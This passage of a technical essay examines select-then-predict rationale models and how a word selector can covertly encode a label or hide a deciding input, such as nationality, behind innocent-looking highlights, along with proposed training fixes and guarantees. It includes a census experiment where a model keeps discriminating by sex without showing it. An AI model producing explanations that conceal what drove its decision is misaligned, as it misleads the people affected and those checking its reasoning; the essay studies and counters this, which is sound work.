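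The most direct way to keep the selector from making the decision is to make it too simple to classify the text. A rule that keeps the first twenty words can't base its choice on the word "Iran". Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model does make a decision during selection, but the decision isn't hidden, because the label comes from the score of the sentence the user sees.

FRESH also picks words by a simple rule, but the full-text classifier that scores the words plays much the same role as $c'$. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' construction, FRESH doesn't pick a different kind of word for each label, and its predictor's errors never change the selector, so the two networks can't develop a code together. Training in separate stages therefore reduces the risk of a hidden decision, but the scores may still reflect what the first classifier concluded from the full text, and the predictor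 could learn any pattern that results.

A selector could also be powerful but have no information about the task. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a component that only summarizes, without access to the labels or the question the predictor has to answer, so it couldn't tailor its summary to a particular label. They wrote in 2021 that this was hard to achieve and that no model then had the property. It also wouldn't suit every task. If the label depends on whether one sentence follows from another, a general summary of either sentence might leave out the detail that matters. Such a selector could still produce accidental patterns. If it happened to keep more words from angry reviews, the predictor could learn to rely on the word count, even though no single part of the model had made a hidden decision.

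The last option is to keep a complex selector but make sure that people can predict its behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than understanding the network, but in a small study by Zheng and colleagues, graduate students did little better than chance. In the preprint of their paper, Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that testing whether people can predict a model's decisions won't necessarily reveal a dominant selector. Someone might correctly predict that the review would be labelled "negative", with "disappointed" highlighted, without knowing that "Iran" was responsible. A more useful test would have people predict what happens to the highlight when an unselected word changes.

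How far the explanation has to go may also depend on who needs it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of a faithfulness standard should take into account the rules on what an explanation must disclose and the purposes of disclosure. Its case study is a procedure for writing adverse action notices, which tell people in the United States why a lender turned them down. An applicant who suspects that their nationality counted against them needs to know what the selector did with it, so an account of the predictor alone would not be enough. Someone who uses rationales to search a help forum, as in Lei and colleagues' experiment, only needs the search to find similar questions.

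### Constructed examples and trained models

The claim that the design makes a model's decisions explainable covers every model with the architecture, so one counterexample refutes it, even one that Zheng and colleagues built by hand. Defenders can object that a failure being possible doesn't mean it happens. That objection has more force when somebody wants to know whether to trust a particular model, because a selector that could make a hidden decision might not do so.

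Zheng and colleagues say that a flexible selector can learn to combine the roles of $c'$ and $s'$ without anyone training it to, but their construction doesn't show how likely this is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that Trojans are just as reasonable a result of training as any other unless developers actively prevent them. The cost function that Lei and colleagues minimize partly supports this argument. Highlighting "Interesting" adds $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ to the cost, because the mask selects one word and switches once. Highlighting "Interesting movie" adds $2\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. An honest highlight of "disappointed" in the middle of the review adds $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$. The penalties therefore do little to discourage the counting code, and may even favour it. With this code, the predictor's error would be as low as a full-text classifier's.

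There is also evidence against this, because a model that had learned a perfect code would be about as accurate as a full-text classifier, and select-then-predict models usually aren't. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a further failing of the design, and report that the joint method's error on long film reviews was 160 percent higher than a full-text classifier's. But it's hard to see why a selector that made accurate hidden decisions and passed them on reliably would lose so much accuracy. The film-review model had probably not learned a code as effective as the one Zheng and colleagues constructed.

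That doesn't rule out hidden decisions in trained models. A selector might decide the label for some texts and not for others, or it might classify poorly because yes-or-no choices make it hard to train. Jacovi and Goldberg could predict some trained models' labels from the mask alone better than chance, although they add that this doesn't prove the predictors were using the mask.

### Whether people's reasons are any better

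Another reply is that critics hold models to a standard people don't meet. A person who points to "disappointed" in the review can't fully explain why that word caught their attention, and may be wrong about what influenced them. We accept such reasons anyway, so perhaps we should accept a rationale from a model whose selector is unexplained.

Jacovi and Goldberg contrast select-then-predict models with people, who normally read the whole text, reach a decision and then mark the words that support it. Marking the words doesn't reduce a person's accuracy, because the decision didn't depend on the marking. A select-then-predict model is meant to select the words first and then decide from them, though readers who see similar highlights may assume that it worked as a person does. If the selector has made a hidden decision, those readers would also be wrong about whether the highlighted words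 were the reason for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also note that people sometimes give explanations to justify themselves or persuade others. But someone who asks a model for an explanation usually wants to know how it reached its decision, so the fact that people's reasons can be misleading is a poor argument for accepting misleading reasons from a model. If a manager rejected applicants because of their nationality but blamed their spelling, nobody would excuse it on the grounds that other managers do the same.

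The comparison suggests a practical way to check a suspicious rationale. A manager can't reconsider an application with a fresh mind, so it's hard to find out what they would have decided if one detail had been different. A model, however, can process the same review repeatedly. A user who suspects that "Iran" affected the label can replace it with "Hawaii", leave everything else unchanged and see whether the label changes. But the user can't rely on the rationale to choose which words to replace, because the word responsible may be one that the model didn't highlight.

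## How the choice of words can carry the answer

We can make the critics' worry precise by measuring how much information the selector's choice of words can hold. A selector with $N$ possible masks can convey up to $\log_2 N$ bits, and one bit is enough to distinguish two possibilities, such as "positive" and "negative".

### How many masks a short rationale allows

Suppose that the selector must pass on exactly four words of a 20-word review. The number of ways to choose them is

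$$\binom{20}{4} = \frac{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 4845,$$

which is about 12.2 bits. If the four words have to be adjacent, the passage can start at any of the first 17 words, which leaves 17 masks, or about 4.1 bits.

| Rule for a 20-word text | Possible masks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any four words | 4,845 | 12.2 |
| Four adjacent words | 17 | 4.1 |
| Any one word | 20 | 4.3 |
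| Either the first word or the last | 2 | 1 |
| Always the first four words | 1 | 0 |

Keeping rationales short doesn't by itself stop a selector from encoding the label in its choice of words. A selector that passes on a single word has more masks to choose from than one that passes on four adjacent words from the same text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives the example of a selector that passes on only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. Requiring the selected words to be adjacent wouldn't rule this out, because each rationale is a single word.

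The table is for a predictor that can see where the selected words stood in the text. A developer could hide their positions by deleting the unselected words instead of blanking them. But this would not stop a code of periods and commas like the one that *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes.

Only the last rule in the table prevents the selector from encoding the label in its choice of words, and it also prevents the selector from looking for evidence. Pointing to the right word out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, more than four times the number needed for the label. Any selector with enough freedom to find the evidence in a particular review can therefore also pass on a label. The calculation doesn't show that a trained selector will do this, which depends on what training rewards.

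### Why the training objective can favour a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove two results about joint training. They write about features, which can be words, pixels or medical measurements. In their setup, the selector and predictor together try to maximize the average of

$$\log m_p(y \mid h \odot x) - \lambda R(h).$$

Here $m_p(y \mid h \odot x)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. Its logarithm is at most zero, and equals zero when the predictor is certain of the correct label. The penalty $R(h)$ grows with the number of selected features.

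Their Lemma 1 concerns a task with $K$ classes and $D$ features, where $K \le D$ and the input fully determines the label. The best solution then selects at most one feature from each input.

The proof constructs a code that gives each class its own position, so the first word stands for class 1, the second for class 2, and so on. The selector works out the class from the whole text and passes on only the word at that position. The predictor ignores the word and reads the class from its position, so it always predicts the right class with certainty. Any solution that sometimes selects two or more words can't be the best, because switching to the code for every input with a non-empty selection would reduce the penalty without making any prediction worse.

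The film review about Iran easily meets the condition $K \le D$, since there are two classes and the review has thirteen words. If the penalty is the number of words in the rationale, a genuine six-word rationale such as "only disappointed that it's so short" receives six times the penalty of a one-word code.

The lemma doesn't imply that the selected feature is irrelevant. If "disappointed" determined the label by itself, selecting it would score exactly as well under the objective as selecting "movie" as a code for "negative". But some labels depend on a combination of words, such as "not" and "good", and the best solution then can't include the whole combination. If it still predicts every label correctly, some of the information must come from which word was selected.

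The assumptions are strong, but some can be relaxed. Real labels are noisy, so even the whole text may justify only 80 percent confidence in "negative". A further lemma by Jethani and colleagues covers this case by letting each mask stand for a list of class probabilities. A 20-word text has 211 masks that keep at most two words (one empty, 20 with one word and 190 with two). That is enough to give each of 100 confidence levels its own mask, so the selector never needs to pass on more than two words.

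The lemma also requires a penalty that grows with every extra word. Dai and Goebel's method instead sets a target share of the text to select, so the lemma does not imply that its rationales would shrink to one word. However, a code would still predict as well as any selection that doesn't encode the answer, and a longer rationale allows more masks to build a code from.

The lemma's most important limitation is that it describes the best possible solution, which training may never reach. A perfect code works only if the selector can classify the text perfectly and both networks learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues trained a digit classifier that came close with one pixel per image, but the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

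### Inputs that only decide which other inputs matter

Lemma 2 concerns a subtler omission, in which the selected inputs are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood measurement that indicates heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart help to predict the outcome. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin here is a control-flow input, which means it only determines which other inputs matter.

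The proof compares a selector that passes on both the troponin value and the relevant image with one that passes on only the image. With only the image, the predictor can still infer whether troponin was abnormal, because it receives a heart image only when it was. Both strategies therefore allow equally good predictions, but leaving out troponin incurs a smaller penalty. Joint training steers the selector towards leaving it out, so the user never sees the measurement that made the image relevant.

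More generally, the lemma assumes that a decision tree describes how the label depends on the input. Each path through the tree ends in a different set of inputs, and these inputs determine the label probabilities. The sets must differ, because otherwise the selection wouldn't show which path applied. If a chest X-ray were the relevant image whether or not troponin was abnormal, and troponin changed only how to interpret it, the selector would have to pass on the troponin value too.

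The proof shows that the strategy that includes troponin can't be the best, because another strategy does better. It doesn't show that this other strategy is the best. A code of the kind in Lemma 1 might do even better, since it wouldn't need a relevant image at all.

A doctor who sees only an X-ray highlighted would be right that the predictor used it. But if the laboratory had mixed up two patients' blood samples, and the wrong troponin result had led the model to use the wrong image, the doctor would have no reason to check that result, because only the X-ray was highlighted. This differs from the counting model in the previous section, where the highlighted words were useless as evidence.

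### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers both cases. A rationale provides both the words it contains and the fact that the selector chose them. Encoding occurs when knowing that the selector chose those words gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves provide.

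Let $v$ be a set of positions in the text, and let $x_v$ be the words at those positions. Let $E_v$ equal 1 if the selector chooses exactly those positions, and 0 otherwise. A rationale that shows the words $a$ at positions $v$ is encoding if

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \ne P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

The left side is the probability of the label among texts for which the selector produces this rationale. The right side is the probability of the label among all texts with the same words in the same places, including those for which the selector would have chosen a different rationale. A selector counts as encoding if it has a nonzero probability of producing such rationales.

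In the 200 invented reviews from the previous section, the probability of "negative" is 0.6 when a review contains "disappointed". It rises to 0.9 when the selector chooses that word, which it does only if the review mentions Iran.

Puli and colleagues show that encoding requires two things. The words in the rationale must not be enough to determine that the selector would choose them, and the selection must give information about the label beyond what those words give. A selector that always picks the same positions is not encoding, because it fails the first requirement. A selector that chooses between two words based on a random detail of the text, unrelated to the label or to those words, is not encoding either, because it meets only the first requirement.

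Without encoding, the two probabilities are equal, and a reader can judge the evidence from the words alone. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". It doesn't make a rationale useful, since a selector that always showed the word "the" would also have it.

### Three ways to encode

In position-based encoding, the selector encodes the label in its choice of positions, and the values at those positions are irrelevant. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and their hair colour if it isn't. Neither is a symptom of pneumonia, but a predictor that learns this rule can do as well as one that sees the whole medical record. Zheng and colleagues' counting model works in a similar way.

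Prediction-based encoding is harder to notice because the selected words look like evidence. The selector first works out a label from the whole text, then picks the word that would most strongly suggest that label on its own. Consider three reviews adapted from Puli and colleagues' example:

| Review | Opinion of the film | Selected word |
|---|---|---|
| "My day was terrible, but the movie was good." | Positive | "good" |
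| "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." | Negative | "terrible" |
| "The movie was terrible, but the day was not great." | Negative | "terrible" |

The fourth word is "terrible" in all three reviews. If the reviews are equally common, the probability of "negative" given that word alone is two thirds. But the selector passes the word on only when the review is negative, so "negative" is certain once the word is selected. In the middle review, "terrible" describes the writer's day, and the selector determined the opinion of the film from "not great". Zheng and colleagues' disguised model, which picks the three most positive or most negative words, can encode its answer in the same way.

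In marginal encoding, the selector uses a control-flow input to find the relevant evidence, then leaves that input out of the rationale. Troponin is one example, and Puli and colleagues also give one in text. A review says "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending determines which adjective describes the film. A selector that shows only the right adjective, "hollow" or "resplendent", omits the ending that readers need to know it is right.

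### The three-coin example

Puli and colleagues' simplest example of marginal encoding uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each showing 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the label $y$ copies $a$ with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If $c = 0$, it copies $b$ in the same way. The selector reads $c$ but shows only $a$ or $b$, whichever $y$ is likely to match.

Suppose that the user sees $a = 1$. If they don't take into account why the selector showed $a$, they have to allow for both values of $c$. When $c = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. When $c = 0$, the label depends on $b$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. The average is

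$$P(y = 1 \mid a = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.7.$$

But the selector shows $a$ only when $c = 1$. A user who knows this can rule out the other case, so the probability is 0.9.

| What the user knows | Probability that $y = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The value of $c$, but not $a$ or $b$ | 0.5 |
| $a = 1$ | 0.7 |
| $a = 1$, and the selector showed $a$ | 0.9 |
| $a = 1$, and the selector showed $b$, whose value is unknown | 0.5 |

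The rationale is encoding because 0.9 differs from 0.7. The hidden coin $c$ alone does not help predict the label, so a search for unselected inputs that correlate with the label would miss it. Some published scores also miss it.

The rationale is even more puzzling if the label always copies the chosen coin. For example, let $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. When $c = 0$, the user sees $b = 1$ and the label is 1. When $c = 1$, the user sees $a = 0$ and the label is 0. Nothing in the rationale explains why the selector switched coins.

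The selector could avoid encoding by showing $c$ as well. A user who saw $a = 1$ and $c = 1$ would put the probability at 0.9 without knowing anything about the selector. But this rationale contains two coins instead of one, so the length penalty discourages it, as expected from Lemma 2.

### A stricter standard

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define label leakage in nearly the same way as Puli and colleagues define encoding. They also define feature leakage, which occurs when the selection reveals something about the unselected inputs themselves. In their example, the label is the sum of two fair coins:

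| First coin | Second coin | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The first coin is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The second coin is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The second coin is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The sum depends on both coins. This selector never shows more than one, but the predictor can always get the sum right because the choice of what to show also reveals the value of what is left out. For example, if the rationale shows that the second coin is 1, the first coin must be 0, because otherwise the selector would have shown the first coin instead.

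Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the selected values. For a selector without randomness, this means that whenever it returns the mask $h$ for a text $x$,

$$h \odot x = h \odot x' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad m_s(x') = h$$

for every other possible text $x'$. Editing an unselected word then can't change the mask. This removes the main limitation of the guarantee that defenders rely on, which held only while the mask stayed the same. With this condition, no edit to the unselected words can change the label, provided that the result is a text that could occur.

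One counterexample proves leakage. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" moves the highlight away from "disappointed", the selector leaks. A selector that chooses between two words because of an irrelevant detail also leaks, since its choice reveals that detail, but this kind of leak isn't encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense. Someone who only wants to know whether the words are good evidence for the label can ignore it, but an applicant who wants proof that their nationality had no influence on the selection needs a selector that doesn't leak at all.

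The condition rules out some sensible selectors. One that shows the most negative word in a review has to compare that word with all the others. If someone changed "short" to "catastrophic", the selector would switch to the new word, so its original choice depended on a word it didn't show. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model also violates the condition, because it shows the highest-scoring sentence. Its choice reveals that no other sentence scored higher, which often gives a little information about the label too. Leakage and encoding are therefore not always signs of a misleading code, and how much information the selection adds matters as well as whether it adds any.

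### What the definition of encoding leaves out

Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding covers only the selector and the probabilities of texts and labels, not the predictor. A rationale can therefore be encoding even if the predictor doesn't use the extra information. In the three-coin example, a predictor might output whatever value it receives, regardless of which coin the value came from. It would then output 1 for $a = 1$ whether the right probability was 0.7 or 0.9.

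This simple predictor is still right 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if the selector always showed $a$. The selector's access to $c$ makes the predictions more accurate even though the predictor has learned no code. The same happens with the reviews about Iran, where the predictor only has to treat "disappointed" as negative and "interesting" as positive. So encoding can occur even when the predictor uses words in their ordinary sense. But in the pneumonia example the predictor has to learn the code, since height and hair colour are useless without it.

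The definition also leaves open what $y$ stands for. Puli and colleagues say it can be the correct label when explaining the data, or the model's output when explaining the model. A user disputing a model's decision needs $y$ to be the model's output. In that case, for a select-then-predict model without randomness, the rationale "disappointed" encodes if the model gives the label "positive" to some other reviews with that word in the same place. Most flexible selectors would probably meet this condition, because a review can contain "disappointed" and also contain stronger praise for the selector to pass on.

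Encoding also doesn't require a hidden decision. In the three-coin example, the selector's only input is $c$, which by itself gives no information about the label, so the selector can't have chosen a label before selecting a coin.

A code can even begin by accident, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a period, so a period doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the period in 55 positive reviews and 45 negative ones. The predictor therefore receives periods slightly more often from positive reviews, and may learn to treat a period as a positive sign. Joint training then rewards the selector for picking periods in positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern. Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review in which a model trained by the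 2016 joint method selected only a period, although they describe the example as cherry-picked.

A selector can also make a hidden decision without encoding. For example, each review might state the same star rating in its opening and closing sentences. The selector reads the closing sentence and chooses a label, then shows the opening rating if the label is negative and the closing rating if it is positive. Either rating fully determines the label, so the choice between them adds no information about it, and there is no leakage by Oosterhuis and colleagues' standard. Yet when the label is negative, this is what Jacovi and Goldberg call a dominant selector, because it bases its decision on the closing sentence but shows the opening one.

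The difference would matter if a reviewer opened with "one star" by mistake and closed with "five stars". The selector would use the closing sentence to classify the review as "positive" and show only "five stars", so the user would not see that the review also contained the opposite rating. Someone could find out how the selector treats such a review only by testing it on reviews with conflicting ratings or examining how the network computes its choice.

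## Training the model so that the selector cannot pass on an answer

A selector can pass on a label in code only if the predictor has learned to read the code. Some researchers therefore keep the design and attribute the problem to joint training. They argue that if the predictor learned nothing from the choice of words, the selector would have to find real evidence. Their methods deal fairly well with codes made of commas or first words. A dominant selector is harder to prevent because it shows ordinary words with their ordinary meaning, which the predictor can read without a code.

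### Training the predictor on random words

REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, gives the two networks different training inputs. For each text, a coin toss at every position decides whether the predictor receives the word there. With $r$ for this random mask and $h$ for the selector's mask, the predictor tries to maximize the average of

$$\log m_p(y \mid r \odot x),$$

while the selector tries to maximize the average of

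$$\log m_p(y \mid h \odot x) - \lambda \sum_t h_t.$$

In joint training, both networks work towards the selector's objective. Here the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it has no examples from which to learn a code. At best, it can output the probability of the label among all texts that have the selected words in the same places. Puli and colleagues use this same probability in their definition of encoding, to represent what the selected words indicate about the label on their own.

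In the 200 invented reviews from earlier, a jointly trained model could reach 80 percent accuracy by showing "disappointed" when a review mentions Iran and "interesting" when it doesn't. A predictor trained on random words outputs "negative" with probability 0.6 for either word, so choosing between them this way doesn't improve accuracy. If the hundred reviews that don't mention Iran name some other country, the model can still reach 80 percent, but only if the selector shows the country.

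REAL-X also rewards the selector for showing control-flow inputs. In the three-coin example, a jointly trained predictor learns that it receives $a$ only when $c = 1$, so showing $c$ adds nothing. A REAL-X predictor outputs 0.7 for $a = 1$ alone and 0.9 for $a = 1$ with $c = 1$. Showing $c$ raises the average log-probability of the correct label from −0.44 to −0.33, which outweighs the penalty as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.12. With $\lambda$ at 0.05 or 0.1, REAL-X always selected the control-flow input in Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, but with a larger penalty the selector would omit it again.

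This assumes that the predictor has learned the right probabilities for every possible extract, which is hard with text. Random masks keep about half the words. In a 20-word review, only 0.6 percent of masks keep four words or fewer, and in a 140-word review, practically none keep as little as a tenth of the words. The predictor is therefore rarely trained on extracts as short as a typical rationale, and the selector may learn to find those for which the predictor's probabilities are wrong. Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X on synthetic data and images, but not on text.

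FRESH cuts the opposite connection, so its selector never learns from the predictor, but its predictor still learns from the selector's extracts. Suppose the classifier that scores the words relied on "Iran", but its scores happened to favour "disappointed" in reviews containing that word and "interesting" in the rest. The FRESH predictor would then reach 80 percent, as in joint training. This would be a coincidence, but the method doesn't rule it out. A developer could cut both connections by pairing FRESH's selector with a predictor trained on random extracts.

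### Checking what the selector left out

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is trained to help the predictor while keeping the third network's accuracy low, a method called complement control. A selector that shows only the first word for one label and only the last word for the other now does badly, because it leaves nearly all the evidence to the third network. Omitting "Iran" is also penalized, since the third network can use it.

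Zheng and colleagues object that a full rationale can carry a cue just as well as a short one. For instance, the selector might pass on every opinion in the review, plus one period if the label is "positive". The remaining words then contain no opinions, and the predictor can use the period and ignore the opinions. The third network might detect the missing period, but that is hard in a review with a dozen periods, especially if the developer deletes the selected words instead of blanking them.

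Complement control also misses control-flow inputs. When the selector shows coin $a$, the third network receives $b$ and $c$. It can infer that the label probably matches $a$, but it doesn't receive $a$, so its best guess is right half the time. The selector therefore fully meets the requirement while hiding the coin that determined its choice.

### Checking the rationale with a full-text classifier

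Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, use the extra network differently. They train a classifier $m_f$ on full texts, freeze it, and have it read the rationales too. With $\ell$ for the prediction error and $\Omega$ for the penalties on length and breaks, the cost is

$$\ell(y,\, m_p(h \odot x)) + \ell(y,\, m_f(h \odot x)) + \Omega(h).$$

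The selector must now choose words from which the frozen classifier also outputs the correct label. A dash or a first word won't work, because the classifier's training gave it no link between either one and the label. Since the classifier is frozen, it can't learn the code later.

Their evidence that ordinary joint training needs such a check comes from hotel reviews. A jointly trained predictor did well on its own selector's rationales for the quality of service, but it had not learned from them how to tell a good review from a bad one. When they gave it the full reviews, it recognized only 1 percent of the positive ones, and for cleanliness it recognized none.

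They also trained a selector to signal the answer. Before normal training on beer reviews, they taught it to pass on the first word of a review if the review was positive and to leave that word out if it was negative. They stopped this pretraining at different levels of success, then trained the whole model and compared its rationales with the words that people had marked.

| How often the planted code matched the label | Joint training: accuracy | Joint training: agreement with people (F1) | With the frozen classifier: accuracy | With the frozen classifier: agreement (F1) |
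|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 83.1 | 55.7 |
| About 67% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 82.9 | 53.6 |
| About 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 79.1 | 51.2 |
| About 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 78.6 | 49.7 |

In the last row, the jointly trained model was right 87.6 percent of the time using words that people would almost never have chosen, presumably because it kept using the code. The frozen classifier prevented that collapse, but agreement was still below the 66.6 that the same method scored without a planted code.

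The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than these results. It is supposed to prove that, once training reaches its best solution, the ordinary predictor gives the same output for the rationale as for the full text. But the loss never trains that predictor on full texts, so its output for them could be anything. The steps before the last show only that the two classifiers agree on the rationale. In practice, the predictor classified full hotel and beer reviews well in most cases.

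The frozen classifier cannot detect a dominant selector. It learned from full reviews that "disappointed" usually signals a negative review, so it outputs "negative" for that word even if the selector chose it because of "Iran".

### Attacking the predictor

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu and colleagues trace accidental codes to a sampling error. Earlier methods treated the extracts as a fair sample of the data, even though the selector had chosen them. The previous section's link between periods and positive reviews came only from the selector's choices, so cleaning the data can't remove it.

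Their remedy relies on the fact that a meaningless pattern also occurs in texts with the other label. They train a second selector, the attacker, to pick words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as a positive sign, the attacker can pick a period from a negative review. They then train the predictor to output 50–50 for whatever the attacker picked, while it keeps learning the correct labels from the ordinary selector's choices. Genuine evidence is harder to attack, because a thoroughly negative review contains no praise to pick.

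Many reviews contain both praise and blame, however, and the attacker could teach the predictor to distrust real evidence. Let $p_+$ be the share of positive reviews that contain praise, and $p_-$ the share of negative ones that do. If the selector always finds the praise in positive reviews and the attacker always finds it in negative ones, the predictor's confidence that praise means "positive" settles at

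$$1 - \frac{p_-}{2(p_+ + p_-)}.$$

If praise appears in 90 percent of positive reviews and 30 percent of negative ones, the value is 0.875. Liu and colleagues point out that it can't fall below 0.75 as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

A period occurs in practically every review, so $p_+$ and $p_-$ are both about 1. If the selector always picks the period in positive reviews, the formula implies that the predictor's confidence settles at 0.75, and it still outputs "positive". The attack makes the code less rewarding than good evidence, so training favors switching to evidence, but the code can still pass on the answer.

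The measured results were better than this worst case. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary jointly trained predictor, but only about half the time, close to chance, against one trained with the remedy. Agreement with human-marked words rose in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points, although each text result comes from a single training run. Agreement with people is also a poor way to detect a dominant selector. Someone marking the review about Iran might well choose "disappointed", so a model that highlighted that word would score full marks regardless of what had determined the label.

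### Selectors that do not know the task

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest giving the selector no information about the task, so that it cannot make a hidden decision. Liu and colleagues tried something similar for a different purpose. They trained a selector only to keep its selections to about 10 percent of the text and reasonably continuous, so it chose words from beer reviews more or less at random. A predictor trained on these extracts still reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full texts was right only about 58 percent of the time on the same extracts, so they contained little real evidence.

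Liu and colleagues take the 95 percent as a sign that a predictor will use any trivial pattern the selector gives it. But the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized the training extracts. In that case, the selector had passed on no answer and very little other information, because it chose words without any signal about what they would be used for.

A language model that summarizes the text might keep more of the substance, even without being given the question. But it would be blind to the question only in a weak sense, because a model that has processed thousands of film reviews can easily infer that the reader wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film.

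Liu and colleagues did use a language model to pick words, but they trained it on the task's labels. They had the model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, write both a label and an extract. Its agreement with human-marked words was 60.2 for the appearance of beer and 50.4 for its palate, compared with 57.8 and 62.0 for their own method at the setting with the shortest extracts. But the model wrote the label before it picked the words, and no separate predictor had to work from the extract alone, so the design's guarantee doesn't apply.

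### Adding a selector that tries to mislead

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) takes its design from interactive proofs, in which a verifier has to reach the right conclusion without trusting whoever supplies the evidence. The predictor, Arthur, receives extracts from two selectors. Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the correct label, and Morgana selects features that lead it to a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify which selector chose an extract, and Arthur may answer "Don't know".

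Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and all of them show sea and sky. Merlin could pass on the sea for boats and the sky for islands. But Morgana could then pass on the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then get a correct answer only by selecting something that boats have and islands don't.

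Two error rates show how well this has worked. For two classes, let $\varepsilon_c$ be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to output the correct label from Merlin's selection, and $\varepsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana gets the wrong label out of Arthur, each taken for the worse class. A developer can measure both on test data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\alpha^{-1}B^{-1}\varepsilon_s}.$$

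Precision is the average probability that another input with the same features in the same places has the same label, regardless of what any selector would have shown for that input. When precision is high, the selected words are good evidence by themselves, and knowing that they were selected adds little. $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use one of Merlin's features.

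The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, accounts for datasets in which Arthur can classify most pictures correctly from features that are individually uninformative. In an example with fourteen pictures, one class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. The other class has six pictures with one of those fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Each individual fruit and fish appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either class. Yet Arthur can treat fruit as a sign of the first class and fish as a sign of the second and be right for twelve of the fourteen pictures. Morgana can exploit this only on the two pictures with six items. Here $\kappa$ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of 0.36, which is below the true value of 0.5. If $\kappa$ were wrongly set to 1, the formula would give 0.71, which is above the true value.

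Complement control has the same limitation. In the twelve simple pictures, once the selector has taken the only fruit or fish, nothing remains for the third network to use.

With both error rates at 5 percent and classes of equal size, the guarantee depends heavily on the two quantities that nobody measures:

| $\kappa / \alpha$ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
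| 17 | 0.48 |

Wäldchen and colleagues show that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of different selections that one input allows. If the selector picks four adjacent words from a 20-word text, that number is 17, which already makes the guarantee worse than a coin toss. If it can pick any four words, the number is 4,845. They conjecture that real values are much smaller, or that Merlin would find it too hard to exploit a large one. In their tests with pairs of handwritten digits, the bound calculated on that assumption never exceeded the precision they measured, but it became very loose for small selections, which most users of rationales want.

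*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) applies the same game to images after another network has turned each image into a list of recognizable concepts. It treats the theory as a motivation for the method because $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly requires the same selection to recur in many inputs. That happens with a short list of concepts, but rarely with four particular words at four particular places in a review.

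The guarantee also applies only to the average precision across inputs. With an average of 0.90, as few as half of the inputs could have rationales with a precision above 0.80, so the guarantee may not satisfy someone disputing a single decision.

### Hiding a forbidden feature

The experiment most relevant to a dominant selector uses census records. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a model to accept only men, let Merlin show Arthur one feature per person, and penalized Merlin for showing "sex". This penalty resembles training a selector to imitate human highlights, which would keep it from showing "Iran".

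Without Morgana, Merlin learned to show "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the model kept discriminating without showing "sex". When Arthur had to withstand Morgana at least 90 percent of the time, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. With a heavier penalty, Merlin stopped showing "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45 percent, so the model no longer discriminated successfully.

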